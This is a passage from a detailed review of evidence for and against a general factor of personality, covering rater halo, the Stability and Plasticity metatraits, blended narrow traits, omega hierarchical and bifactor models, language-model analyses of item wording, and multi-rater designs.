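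In Study 3 of the 2009 paper, the halo factor was more strongly related to self-esteem than to self-ratings of the Big Five. Anusic and colleagues concluded that halo in self-ratings reflects an overly positive view of oneself, not just a way of filling in questionnaires. Schimmack later used the Big Five, acquiescence and the evaluative factor together to predict self-esteem among Canadian visitors to a personality website. The evaluative factor had the largest coefficient, .43, compared with .33 for emotional stability. Schimmack points out on Replication Index that rating bias alone could also explain this, because high self-esteem is desirable and the bias would raise self-esteem ratings too. In Study 4 of the 2009 paper, halo was stable over short intervals, which would be expected whether it reflects inflated self-regard or social effectiveness.

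Some evidence suggests that halo is not private to the rater. Hendrikson (2013), in *Halo-alfa-beeta mudel isiksuseomaduste kirjeldamiseks*, a student paper from the University of Tartu, used self-ratings from 355 students and the combined ratings of two people close to each of them. Halo scores from the two sources correlated .46, and Hendrikson concluded that the factor is a sum of positive traits that others can also see. But the model fitted poorly, and because of computational problems he had to correlate estimated scores instead of the factors themselves.

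Estimated scores on the general factor can correlate across raters who share no halo, because the raters can agree on each trait separately. Suppose two raters' standardized scores correlate .40 on each of five traits, and that different traits correlate .20 within each rater's answers but not at all across raters. Each rater's sum of the five scores then has a variance of 5 + 20(.20), or 9, and the two sums have a covariance of 5(.40), or 2, so they correlate 2/9, about .22. Hendrikson's .46 is higher, but agreement on separate traits could account for part of it, which weakens it as evidence for a shared factor. The same is true of the finding that observers' judgements of ego-resiliency predicted the self-reported general factor, since both scores combine several traits on which self-raters and observers can agree separately.

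If the halo factor were a real social skill, one would also expect it to improve people's lives in ways their families notice. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim tested this in 2019 with 458 students and both their parents, in a study Schimmack summarises in Replication Index's *Are Positive Illusions Really Good for You?*. They estimated halo from each person's self-ratings and used it to predict what all three family members' ratings of that person's well-being had in common. The ratings covered satisfaction with life overall and with particular areas of it, and the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings. The halo factor had no significant relation to this shared judgement for students, mothers or fathers, but it was much more strongly related to people's ratings of their own well-being.

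This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that high scorers are better adjusted, but the study was too small to detect effects that were less than moderate. In a meta-analysis, Dufner and colleagues found an average correlation of .12 between self-enhancement and informant-rated well-being across 22 studies, so a small benefit remains possible. A socially skilled person may also be no happier than anyone else.

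### Desirability scales as controls

Supporters of the general factor reply that they have tested for bias and still found the factor. Rushton and Erdle (2010), in *No Evidence that Social Desirability Response Set Explains the General Factor*, used the Lie scale of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which asks about small faults that almost everyone has. People who deny most of them get a high score. The scale correlated with the traits that define the general factor, but the factor remained when Rushton and Erdle removed the scale's influence from 29 self-ratings by 644 twins. They got the same result with four measures of mood and self-esteem from 133 students, and again with the Big Five in 2011. The student data do little to rule out inflated self-regard, because people with a high opinion of themselves would also report high self-esteem.

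A bigger problem is that the Lie scale mainly measures denial of small misdeeds, and people can admit to those and still greatly overrate their charm or competence. Musek's similar control lowered the average correlation among the Big Five from .23 to .20, which is what one would expect from a mediocre desirability scale even if the general factor were entirely bias. If evaluation caused the whole .23, each trait would correlate .48 with evaluation, the square root of .23. A desirability scale that correlated .40 with evaluation and was otherwise unrelated to the traits would then correlate .19 with each trait. Controlling for it would leave a correlation among the traits of (.23 − .19²)/(1 − .19²), which is .20.

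Informants' ratings partly support Musek's view that scales of desirable responding also measure real conduct. Schimmack tabulates a study of 215 people in which one such scale, the widely used Marlowe-Crowne, correlated .49 with self-reported freedom from depression and .31 with informants' ratings of it. At least part of what the scale measured was therefore visible to others. In another study, of 602 people, a different desirability scale correlated .26 with self-rated emotional stability but only .02 with roommates' ratings of it.

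Scales seem to differ in how much they measure bias and how much they measure real conduct. If the general factor disappeared after researchers controlled for scores on one of these scales, supporters of the trait view could fairly say that the control had removed part of the trait.

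## The view that there are two broad traits, not one

Colin DeYoung, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, accepts that rater bias produces the general factor but thinks that the two metatraits below it are real. These are Stability and Plasticity. *Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) describes them as apparently the highest level of the hierarchy built around the Big Five. Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020) quotes DeYoung saying later that no general factor lies above them, because the correlation between the two metatraits seems to come from rater bias.

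On this view, agreeable people really do tend to be conscientious and calm (Stability), and extraverts tend to be open to experience (Plasticity). But the two traits are unrelated, so steady people are as likely to be unadventurous as adventurous. The halo-alpha-beta model divides the correlations in the same way.

### Digman's 14 studies

Digman (1997), in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, collected the correlations among the Big Five from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults. He extracted factors rather than principal components, then applied varimax rotation. Rotating factors is like turning the axes of a graph without moving the points. Varimax turns them until each trait loads mainly on one factor, while keeping the factors uncorrelated.

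Two factors appeared in every study. The table gives the average loadings for the nine adult studies.

| | Alpha (Stability) | Beta (Plasticity) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .64 | .20 |
| Agreeableness | .57 | .08 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .17 | .60 |
| Openness | .07 | .57 |

Digman interpreted alpha as socialization and beta as personal growth. Because varimax keeps factors uncorrelated, his method could not show directly whether alpha and beta were related. However, the small loadings in the table are all positive, which suggests that the two factors were related. We can estimate the correlation between two traits by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For emotional stability and extraversion, this gives (.64 × .17) + (.20 × .60), or .23. The six correlations between alpha traits and beta traits average about .16, close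 to the .175 in the 2010 meta-analysis. Digman's data therefore contained the weak correlations that a single factor depends on.

Research on trait words in different languages gives the two-factor view some independent support. According to *Toward a Model of Personality Competencies Underlying Social and Emotional Skills*, researchers have had trouble finding all of the Big Five outside the Germanic languages, and only two broad factors, self-regulation and dynamism, seem to appear everywhere. These resemble Stability and Plasticity. But trait words also express approval or disapproval, so the two factors could reflect two qualities that people everywhere admire.

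### Serotonin, dopamine and conformity

DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) named the two traits Stability and Plasticity in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*. They thought Digman's names described the results of a person's development rather than basic tendencies. They defined Stability as a tendency to keep emotions, relationships and goals steady, and Plasticity as a tendency to explore and engage with new things. They took the terms from Stephen Grossberg, who had argued in his work on neural networks that a system needs one part to keep its classifications stable and another to adapt them to new input.

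They proposed that differences in serotonin function contribute to Stability and differences in dopamine function to Plasticity. As evidence for serotonin's role, they cited studies that found low levels of one of its breakdown products in aggressive and impulsive people, and the success of drugs that act on serotonin in treating depression and anxiety. For dopamine, they cited its role in reward and in the response to novelty. Extraversion and openness are also both associated with weaker latent inhibition, which is the tendency to ignore things that previously proved irrelevant. Researchers associate this weakening with more dopamine activity.

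The study tested a prediction that people high in Stability would conform more and people high in Plasticity less. It did not measure brain chemistry. The participants were 245 university students and 222 people from the Toronto area. To measure conformity, DeYoung and colleagues used the Lie scale and a similar Impression Management scale. Like Musek, they thought high scores mostly reflect real conduct. They pointed out that controlling for such scales tends to lower the agreement between self-ratings and observers' ratings, whereas removing bias should raise it.

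Stability strongly predicted greater conformity, with standardised coefficients of .98 among the students and .69 in the community sample. Plasticity predicted less conformity, with coefficients of −.48 among the students, just short of statistical significance on a two-sided test, and −.42 in the community sample. If both results are right, a general factor would hide an important difference between two groups of desirable traits, which relate to conformity in opposite directions.

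The result for Plasticity is weaker than it looks. In both samples, the simple correlations of extraversion and openness with the conformity scales were between −.13 and .04. The negative coefficient appears only when people of equal Stability are compared. Among the students, Stability and Plasticity correlated .45, so the model implies a correlation between Plasticity and conformity of −.48 + (.45 × .98), or about −.04. In the community sample, where the two metatraits correlated .53, the same calculation gives −.05. If Stability and Plasticity were uncorrelated, the coefficients for Plasticity would equal these near-zero correlations. The negative coefficient therefore depends on a correlation between the metatraits that DeYoung later attributed to rater bias.

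Schimmack's reanalysis of the student data, in Replication Index's *More Madness than Genius* (2022), supports this. He added a factor for rating bias and treated the metatraits as independent, and the coefficient for Plasticity shrank to −.06. The 95 per cent interval, −.39 to .26, still allows a moderate negative effect, but the data no longer provide much evidence for one.

Schimmack also questioned whether the link between Stability and conformity comes from the metatrait itself. When he let agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability predict conformity separately, the total effect of Stability was .61, or 37 per cent of the variance (Schimmack gives 27 per cent, but .61 squared is .37). Much of the remaining variance came from what was specific to each trait. He also cited a study in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism all predicted more concern for the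 environment. A single Stability score would hide this pattern, because neuroticism lowers the score.

### What a third level would need

In a three-level hierarchy, a general factor at the third level explains why Stability and Plasticity correlate. The case for that level depends entirely on this single correlation.

When one person supplies all the ratings, the two metatraits correlate substantially. If the traits within each group load equally on their metatrait, the average observed correlations from the 2010 meta-analysis (.175 between the groups, .30 and .31 within them) imply a correlation between the metatraits of .175/√(.30 × .31), or about .57. In 2002 DeYoung and colleagues expected a positive correlation, reasoning that people with secure relationships and steady emotions are better able to explore, and that people who adapt easily can stay stable when their circumstances change.

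But one correlation is not enough to determine how a general factor relates to the metatraits. If *s* and *p* are the loadings of Stability and Plasticity on the general factor, and the factor is the only reason they correlate, then

*s* × *p* = the correlation between Stability and Plasticity

The correlation between the two metatraits is the product of their loadings on the general factor, so it can't determine both loadings. A correlation of .45 fits loadings of .67 and .67, .90 and .50, or 1 and .45 equally well. In the last case, the general factor would be identical to Stability. With three metatraits, there would be three correlations and three loadings, and the equations would normally have a single solution.

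Researchers have to add a constraint to estimate a general factor's loadings from only two metatraits. They usually assume that the two loadings are equal, which makes each one the square root of the correlation between the metatraits. The data cannot test this assumption. A model with a general factor also fits exactly as well as one in which Stability and Plasticity are just correlated, so good fit is not evidence for a general factor. Researchers could use outside information to help fix the loadings, such as an outcome added to the model, but they would have to assume that the outcome is related to both metatraits only through the general factor.

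Factoring the five traits directly can still leave it unclear whether there is one broad trait or two. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* reports a principal component analysis of five scales from one questionnaire. Two components accounted for 60 per cent of the variance and matched the metatraits, Stability (emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and Plasticity (extraversion and openness). Total scores for the two metatraits correlated only .19. A single component accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. Openness loaded .26 on it, while the other four traits loaded between .60 and .78, so the general factor in this sample was roughly Stability plus extraversion.

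The correlation between the metatraits also seems to depend partly on mood and method. *Higher Order Structure of Personality and Mental Health* (2013) tested the two-factor model on samples of 878 and 467 people. The model held up with and without controls for general affectivity (a broad tendency toward good or bad feelings) and for the effect of using a single method. The correlation between Stability and Plasticity was high without these controls and fell with them. DeYoung's view predicts this drop, although supporters of the general factor could say that a cheerful outlook is part of social effectiveness.

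### Could the two metatraits be artefacts as well?

If bias and poor measurement can produce one factor, they might also produce two. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* (2005) reanalysed Digman's 14 correlation matrices and found that, in almost every one, the two-factor model fitted poorly, gave improper solutions (those with impossible values, such as a negative variance), or both.

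This can happen because Plasticity, like the general factor, rests on two indicators. Suppose extraversion and openness correlate .40, and extraversion correlates three times as strongly with the Stability traits as openness does. Extraversion's loading on Plasticity must then be three times that of openness, and the two loadings must multiply to .40. The loading for extraversion would be 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. DeYoung and colleagues came close to this in their student sample, with loadings of .95 for extraversion and .29 for openness.

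An improper solution can therefore result from too few indicators and an unlucky sample, even when the metatraits exist. Combining the samples should make the estimates more stable. R Documentation's *Factor Correlation Matrices of Big Five Model from Digman (1997)*, a guide to a statistical package that includes Digman's data, shows how to do this separately for younger and older participants, and warns of problematic estimates only for the younger group. Still, a structure that fails in most individual studies has less support than Digman's table suggests.

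*Substance and Artifact in the Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five* (McCrae, Jang and colleagues, 2008) compared a substance model, in which the metatraits are heritable parts of personality, with an artefact model, in which the correlations among the Big Five come from evaluative bias. It used data from a cross-national twin study, from American studies in which observers also rated the participants, and from German twins measured by several methods. The artefact models fitted better in every analysis, but models that combined both explanations fitted slightly better still. The metatraits may therefore be real, though they are probably weak.

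There may also be more than one kind of bias. Psychologists distinguish moralistic self-enhancement, in which people claim to be more virtuous than they are and deny improper impulses, from egoistic self-enhancement, in which they exaggerate their social and intellectual abilities. *Alpha and Beta traits and egoistic and moralistic self-enhancement* (2013) studied 416 Italian adults, who rated themselves on the Big Five and on measures of both kinds of self-enhancement. Acquaintances also rated them on the self-enhancement measures.

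Stability was associated mainly with moralistic self-enhancement, and Plasticity with egoistic self-enhancement. These associations held for the part of the self-enhancement scores on which participants and acquaintances agreed, so they did not come only from how people filled in the questionnaire. But response bias and halo also explained a substantial part of both metatraits.

People who exaggerate their virtue raise their scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while people who exaggerate their talents raise their scores for extraversion and openness. A sample containing both would produce Digman's two factors even if the five traits were unrelated. This makes it harder to argue that two factors reflect real traits while a single factor reflects bias.

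Schimmack's main objection is that the scales may partly measure the same thing. If some agreeableness items also measure neuroticism, the two scales will correlate. In Replication Index's *Confirmation Bias is Everywhere*, he points out that this overlap would produce correlations even between one person's ratings of neuroticism and another's ratings of agreeableness. Using several raters removes each rater's own bias, but it does not remove the overlap between the scales.

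In 2020 he tested Plasticity with seven narrow traits from extraversion and eight from openness, using answers from a large online survey. If a single influence affected all 15 traits, most correlations between the two sets should have been positive. Of the 56 correlations, 24 were above .10 and 12 were below −.10. Novelty seeking correlated with nearly every trait, while fantasy and progressive attitudes tended to correlate negatively with the extraversion traits. After he allowed for such overlaps, the extraversion and openness factors had a slightly negative correlation.

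A critic argued in the comments that Schimmack's adjustments had removed the correlation he was looking for, and that questionnaire designers had chosen some of the original scales to keep the broad traits apart. The critic ran an exploratory factor analysis on the same 15 traits, which allows every trait to load on both factors, and found a correlation of .27. The critic converted this into a Plasticity factor with "loadings of about .5", which again assumes that the two loadings are equal. Neither analysis is clearly wrong. Much of the correlation disappears if novelty seeking belongs to both traits, but the correlation should stay if novelty seeking is a sign of something deeper that they share.

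The most thorough reply is *Are the metatraits fact or artifact*, by DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026). They used meta-analytic data and samples from the United States and Croatia, with both trait words and standard questionnaires. To control for acquiescence, they rescaled each person's answers relative to that person's own average, a method called ipsatization. They used several raters to control for individual bias, and models that let items load on more than one trait to control for overlapping content.

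With all these controls applied together, the Big Five still correlated in a pattern that formed two metatraits, Stability and Plasticity. The metatraits did not consistently correlate with each other. This is stronger evidence for two broad traits with no general factor above them than any single-rater study provides, because it accounts for both bias and impure scales. It does not show that either trait has a single cause.

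### Biological tests

Some evidence that the two traits have separate origins comes from infants. DeYoung and colleagues cited a study by Abe and Izard, who recorded the facial expressions of 18-month-olds in a mildly stressful situation and obtained parents' ratings of the children two years later. Negative expressions predicted the three Stability traits, and strong positive expressions predicted extraversion and openness. The children did not rate themselves, so self-flattery cannot explain these results, but a parent who finds a child difficult might still rate that child poorly on all three Stability traits.

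In 2019 Wright and colleagues reported a more direct test of the serotonin hypothesis, in which Stability was linked to the prolactin response, a hormonal measure of how the serotonin system reacts. Schimmack fitted other models to the data they shared. In his analysis, the response was significantly related to conscientiousness but not to agreeableness or neuroticism. Once he added a direct link between the response and conscientiousness, the link to Stability was no longer significant.

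Agreeableness and neuroticism could still be related to serotonin despite the non-significant result, and Schimmack himself calls the study inconclusive. The small size of the effects is a bigger problem for the theory. By his estimates, the prolactin response would produce a correlation of only about .02 between agreeableness and conscientiousness, compared with the .31 in the 2010 meta-analysis, so even a real link would leave nearly all of the correlation unexplained.

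McCrae and colleagues had already advised researchers to look for biological causes in the five traits and their narrower parts, and the result for conscientiousness fits that advice. Schimmack similarly suggests that dopamine may be related to novelty seeking rather than to everything in extraversion and openness. Researchers could test this by checking whether a measure of dopamine function still predicts traits such as sociability and artistic interest among people who are equally drawn to novelty.

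## The view that overlapping scales and statistical models produce the factor

Novelty seeking may belong to both extraversion and openness, and many other narrow traits may also belong to two broad traits. Psychologists call such narrow traits blended variables. If they are common, the scales for the broad traits will correlate even if the broad traits themselves are independent, and neither a general factor nor Stability and Plasticity is needed to explain the correlations. Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and de Vries made this argument in *Higher-order factors of personality* (2009). Other critics add that common statistical choices can turn this overlap into a general factor, or make a weak factor look strong.

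### Narrow traits that belong to two broad ones

An even temper is a plausible blended variable, because people who rarely get angry are both calmer and easier to get along with. Suppose that agreeableness (A) and emotional stability (S) are independent. The agreeableness scale is the sum of sympathy, cooperation and even temper, and the emotional stability scale is the sum of calmness, confidence and resistance to worry. Each narrow trait loads .7 on its own broad trait, except for even temper:

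- sympathy = .7A + remainder
- calmness = .7S + remainder
- even temper = .5A + .5S + remainder

Even temper then correlates .5 × .7, or .35, with each of the three stability traits. No other pair of traits from different scales correlates. The covariance between the two scales is 3(.35), or 1.05, and their variances are 5.38 and 5.94, so they correlate 1.05/√(5.38 × 5.94), or .19. If one of the three stability traits is also blended in the same way, the correlation rises to .35. The correlation between these two scales in the 2010 meta-analysis was .26, so one or two blended traits would be enough to explain it.

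Blends can lower the correlations between desirable traits as well as raise them. Replication Index's *What Lurks Beneath the Big Five* (2019) gives the example of impulsiveness, which goes with both high neuroticism and high extraversion. Because this blend combines an undesirable trait with a desirable one, it lowers the correlation between extraversion and emotional stability. Ashton and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on "same-signed" blends, which combine desirable traits with each other. All ten correlations in the meta-analysis are positive, so same-signed blends would have to outweigh the others for every pair of traits.

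Researchers can't tell from correlations between whole scales whether blends or a higher-order factor produced them, but they can test this with correlations between narrow traits. If a higher-order factor makes agreeableness and emotional stability correlate .30, and sympathy and calmness each load .7 on their respective traits, then sympathy and calmness should correlate about .15 (.7 × .7 × .30). If blends are the only cause, sympathy and calmness should not correlate. Replication Index's *Testing Hierarchical Models of Personality with Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2019) makes the same prediction, and objects that researchers have usually tested higher-order models on Big Five scales, where the results depend on which items the scales contain.

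Ashton and colleagues compared the two models in three samples, using the Big Five Aspect Scales, a 100-item questionnaire by DeYoung and colleagues that divides each of the Big Five into two narrower traits. The blended-variable model fitted better than the higher-order model. Ashton and colleagues also analysed a questionnaire for the HEXACO model, which revises the Big Five and adds a sixth trait, Honesty-Humility (sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed). They found uncorrelated markers of all six traits.

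The uncorrelated markers are the more interesting result, because a factor that influenced everything in the questionnaire would leave few of them. However, anyone who searches a long questionnaire for such markers will probably find some, and they may not be typical of the rest of the questionnaire.

Blends also cause problems in confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which variables load on which factors. Analysts usually let each variable load on one factor and fix its other loadings, the cross-loadings, at zero. In the example, such a model would assign even temper to agreeableness alone. It could then reproduce even temper's correlations of .35 with calmness, confidence and resistance to worry only by making agreeableness and emotional stability correlate. An analyst who put a general factor above the two traits would be explaining a correlation created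 by fixing even temper's loading on emotional stability at zero.

Herrmann and Pfister (2013) note that the more complex models, which allow cross-loadings, are difficult to interpret and often fit less well in new samples. Extra loadings make it easier for a model to fit chance patterns in one sample, so a better fit for a model with blends is convincing only if it is repeated in other samples.

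### How much of a total score is general

A factor that explains the correlations among traits may still account for little of what the scales measure. For standardised variables, omega hierarchical (ωh), the general factor's share of the variance in total scores, is

ωh = (sum of the variables' loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total score

Psychologists more often report coefficient alpha, a measure of how well the variables in a scale hang together. For *k* standardised variables,

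alpha = [*k*/(*k* − 1)] × (1 − *k*/variance of the total score)

This formula contains no general loadings, so alpha can be high without a general factor. *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* (Revelle and Wilt, 2010) illustrates this with sets of six variables, each set with an average correlation of .30. In every set, the variance of the total is 6 + 30(.30), or 15, and alpha is .72. ωh is also .72 when all the correlations are equal, but it is 0 when the variables form two unrelated groups of three with correlations of .75 inside each group.

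Revelle and Wilt then reanalysed datasets that Musek, Rushton and Irwing had used to argue for the general factor, and compared them with five sets of ability tests. They published a fuller critique, *The general factor of personality: A general critique*, in 2013. The table gives the averages from 2010.

| | Personality (8 datasets) | Ability (5 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component's share of the variance | .42 | .44 |
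| General factor's share of the variance in single variables | .16 | .33 |
| ωh | .38 | .73 |

The general factor of personality is as strong as general intelligence by the measure in the first row, but about half as strong by those in the other two. Revelle and Wilt conclude that there is no general factor of personality "worth talking about," though they accept that the Big Five scales correlate and that there are broader factors above them, probably two or three.

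The comparison of ωh is slightly biased against personality, because ωh rises with the number of variables, and most of the personality datasets had only five scales while the ability datasets had between 9 and 24 tests. If every variable loads .40 on a general factor and the variables have nothing else in common, ωh is .49 for five variables and .79 for twenty. The share of variance that the general factor explains in single variables doesn't depend on the number of variables in this way, and it is still twice as large for ability.

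A weak general factor also makes it hard to say who is high on it. Researchers can only estimate people's factor scores from the variables, and in the personality datasets these estimates shared on average 40 per cent of their variance with the factor. If this share is R², two sets of factor scores can fit the data equally well but correlate as low as 2R² − 1. This minimum is .50 for the ability tests, where R² averaged .75, but −.20 for an R² of .40. Two equally well-fitting versions of the general factor of personality could therefore produce rankings of people with a weakly negative correlation.

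A total score can still be useful without a strong general factor. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) analyses ten items about everyday activities, five typical of women and five typical of men. The totals of the two groups correlate only .06. Combined into one scale (scored in a common direction), the ten items have a respectable alpha of .77 but an ωh of only .15. Yet the combined scale correlates .74 with gender, compared with .56 and .52 for the two short scales, because each group of items adds information that the other lacks. A total across the Big Five could likewise predict better than its parts, even if it measures no single disposition.

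### Higher-order models, bifactor models and reversed items

In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the five traits only through broader factors such as Stability and Plasticity. A trait's loading on the general factor is therefore its loading on the broader factor multiplied by that factor's loading on the general factor. Rushton and Irwing fitted such a model to data from 6,412 people and reported that the general factor explained 54 per cent of the variance in Stability and Plasticity, which they called 54 per cent of the "reliable variance". But Stability and Plasticity accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variance in the scales, so the general factor explained only 16 per cent of it (.54 × .30 = .16). Rushton and Irwing also gave this figure, and attributed the difference to measurement error. Revelle and Wilt point out that the scales had reliabilities above .80.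 Most of the remaining variance was therefore specific to each trait rather than error.

In a bifactor model, each variable loads directly on the general factor and on one specific factor. A higher-order model is a restricted version in which the ratio of general to specific variance is the same for every variable in a group. Without this restriction, a bifactor model can fit at least as well even if its general factor includes variance from blends or rating bias. It also tends to give a larger general factor. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, ωh was about .90 in bifactor models and slightly lower in a higher-order model of the same symptoms.

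With either model, the general factor can be little more than one of the variables beneath it. Rushton and Irwing's *A General Factor of Personality in the Comrey Personality Scales* (2009) includes a bifactor analysis of the Multicultural Personality Questionnaire, in which the general factor accounted for 41 per cent of the reliable variance. Flexibility loaded .95 on this factor, three other scales loaded between .36 and .49, and the fifth did not load significantly.

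In another of their analyses, which used the Guilford-Zimmerman Temperament Survey, the general factor explained 36 per cent of the variance in three broad factors. But Revelle and Wilt noticed that one of these, emotional health, loaded .99 and the others only .18 and .24, so emotional health alone accounts for over nine tenths of the 36 per cent. De Vries, who helped to develop the blended-variable model, reanalysed van der Linden's 2010 data a year later and concluded that its general factor was essentially extraversion. If the general factor is close to flexibility in one dataset, emotional health in another and extraversion in a third, it can't be the same disposition in all of them.

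The general factor therefore needs to be compared across questionnaires, as Hopwood, Wright and Donnellan (2011) did in *Evaluating the evidence for the general factor of personality across multiple inventories*. Revelle and Wilt compared the general factors from five Big Five datasets using congruence, which is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings. The values ranged from .79 to .98, and only four of the ten pairs reached .95, the usual standard for a good match. Two sets of ability tests had a congruence of .99. The general factors of personality are thus similar but not interchangeable, which fits the average correlation of .60 that van der Linden and colleagues cite between people's scores on different questionnaires.

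Reversing items before the analysis can also create a general factor. Revelle and Wilt simulated 24 items spread evenly around a circle, so that items close together correlate positively and items on opposite sides correlate negatively. These correlations cancel out, and ωh is 0. When they reversed 12 neighbouring items, those items moved to the same side of the circle as the other 12. Most of the correlations became positive, and ωh rose to .72. In another simulation, 30 items measured five independent traits, but ωh was still .25 because the software could reverse items freely.

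Reversing scales to make their correlations positive is a serious problem in long questionnaires whose scales have no natural direction, but a minor one in the Big Five. Researchers reverse only neuroticism, and they choose its direction by what people consider desirable, before looking at the correlations. If each of the ten correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis had been equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all ten being positive would have been 1 in 1,024. Reversing neuroticism doesn't explain why they are all positive, although it does mean that the factor runs from undesirable to desirable by design.

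### Scales that share meaning

Scales can also overlap because their items mean similar things. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, trained a language model to predict from the text of two items how strongly people's answers to them correlate, then tested it on items it had not seen. According to Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, its predictions correlated .59 with the observed correlations between single items and .84 with those between whole scales. Wording therefore predicted about 70 per cent of the variation in how strongly scales correlate (.84² = .71).

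This suggests that much of what researchers find in people's answers was already in the questionnaires. Two scales that cover the same behaviour will correlate whatever people are like, which is the blended-variable argument applied to single sentences. However, the figure of .84 is weaker evidence about the general factor than it seems, because it covers scales of many kinds, and a model can do well by identifying which of them measure nearly the same thing. The general factor depends on weak correlations between scales meant to measure different things. Hommel and Arslan had also trained the model on correlations from people's answers, so it could have learned real connections between traits, or common rating biases, as well as similarities in meaning.

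Yanitski and Westbury used a language model to turn each of 50 Big Five items into a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings got similar numbers. They factored these similarities and compared the result with answers from 874,434 people. Items with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, with a correlation of .46. Three of the five factors from the item meanings each mainly matched one trait, but the other two mixed most of the extraversion items with five agreeableness items. Both traits involve warmth and sociability, so shared wording may account for some of the correlation between them. That correlation is one of the six weaker ones on which the case for a single factor depends.

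The method is poor at recognising opposites. Items that measure the same trait in opposite directions were about as similar (.58) as items from different traits (.57), although people answer the opposed items in opposite ways. The method also makes nearly all similarities positive, so some kind of general factor is almost bound to appear. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which the general factors from wording and from answers had a congruence of .97. This match means little, because two factors on which every item loads positively and about equally will always be highly congruent.

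Similarity in meaning is probably not the whole explanation either. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave large language models people's answers to Big Five items and had the models predict their answers on other scales. The correlations among the predicted scales closely matched the human ones (R² above .89), much more closely than predictions based on similarity of wording did. The models had evidently learned more about which traits go together than the items themselves express. They could have learned this from accurate descriptions of people or from stereotypes, and raters who share the stereotypes would produce the same correlations.

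### Van der Linden's reply

Van der Linden and colleagues think the blended-variable model only appears to make the general factor disappear. If researchers control for the correlations among narrow traits, the broad traits will no longer correlate, but that doesn't explain why the narrow traits correlated in the first place. They compare this to controlling for the correlations among questionnaire items and then looking for the Big Five, which would probably disappear too.

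This is a good objection to any model that lets narrow traits correlate wherever the data require it. It is weaker against the blended-variable model, which doesn't remove correlations indiscriminately. In the example, the model keeps even temper's correlations with calmness, confidence and resistance to worry, and attributes them to the part of even temper that belongs to emotional stability. It also predicts that sympathy and calmness will be uncorrelated, which could turn out to be false. A model that controlled for every correlation among the items would make no predictions.

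The reply is stronger when it points out that calling even temper a blend does not explain why it depends on two traits, or why blends of desirable traits should outweigh the others. The blended-variable model is compatible with both the social effectiveness view and the evaluative view. A supporter of the first could say that self-control keeps people from losing their temper and that the scales for agreeableness and emotional stability both measure this, while a supporter of the second could say that raters credit people they like with an even temper.

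Under the first answer, social effectiveness would still be a real skill, but it would influence only the narrow traits that need self-control. If sympathy and calmness remained uncorrelated, the skill would not affect every trait, so it would not be a general factor as Revelle and Wilt define one.

### What good fit can show

A model fits well when the correlations it implies are close to those in the data. Poor fit is evidence against a model, especially when another model fits better. Rushton and Irwing had reported a general factor in the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire, but Donnellan and colleagues (2012) could not replicate the finding in an independent sample. A three-factor model fitted better than a one-factor model in both the new sample and the original data.

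Good fit is weaker evidence for a general factor, because very different models can fit equally well. Revelle and Wilt show this with six variables that form two groups. They fitted the same data with three versions of a higher-order model, which differed only in how strongly each group loaded on the general factor. All three fitted identically, but ωh, the estimated share of variance in total scores due to the general factor, was .09, .36 and .41.

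Big Five scales are especially prone to this problem because five scales have only ten correlations between them. An exploratory analysis with two factors must estimate nine independent values, and one with three factors must estimate twelve, which is more than ten correlations can determine. With two factors, such as Stability and Plasticity, the data can't determine the loadings on a general factor above them. Five scales therefore can't determine ωh unless the analyst adds an assumption. Researchers often don't test the alternatives, and Replication Index criticizes psychology journals for tending to publish a preferred model without comparing it with others.

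Even if a model with a general factor fit the data better than every alternative, that would not show that the factor causes anything. Revelle gives the example of 19 body measurements from the United States Air Force, which have much the same hierarchical structure as ability tests, with a general factor of size and an ωh of .53. Size is just a summary of such measurements, so it doesn't cause long arms or a broad chest. Nutrition and growth hormones affect most of the measurements at once, so the factor may well reflect real causes, but researchers could not have learned about either from the model's fit.

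## Whether independent raters agree on the factor

Comparing ratings from different people tests the general factor better than checking how well a model fits. If kind people really tend to be diligent, one rater's score for a person's kindness should correlate with another rater's score for that person's diligence. The scores should not correlate if the link exists only in the raters' minds and they form their opinions independently. Researchers test this with the multitrait-multimethod design, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959.

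### How the comparison works

Suppose three people rate each member of a sample on five traits. That gives 15 sets of scores and 105 correlations between them. Thirty of these are between different traits rated by the same person, and halo can inflate all of them. Fifteen are between different people's ratings of the same trait, and they measure agreement. The other 60, which are the ones that matter for the general factor, are between one person's rating of one trait and another person's rating of a different trait.

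These 60 correlations will be small even if the factor is real, because raters agree only partly about each trait. If one rater's errors are unrelated to another's, and agreement is the same for both traits, then

correlation between rater 1's kindness score and rater 2's diligence score = agreement × correlation between the traits

If two raters' scores for the same trait correlate .50, and two traits themselves correlate .30, one rater's scores for the first trait will correlate .15 with the other rater's scores for the second. Researchers can divide .15 by .50 to recover the .30. Structural models do much the same when they treat each trait as an unobserved variable behind the ratings and estimate how these variables correlate. Psychologists call these estimates latent correlations.

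*The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* (2022) shows why a correlation between different raters' scores on two traits should be divided by the raters' agreement on the same trait. Self-rated agreeableness correlated .21 with self-rated conscientiousness but only .05 with conscientiousness as rated by colleagues. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings of agreeableness correlated just .38, so even if the .21 were entirely real, we would expect only about .08 across raters. The drop to .05 is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

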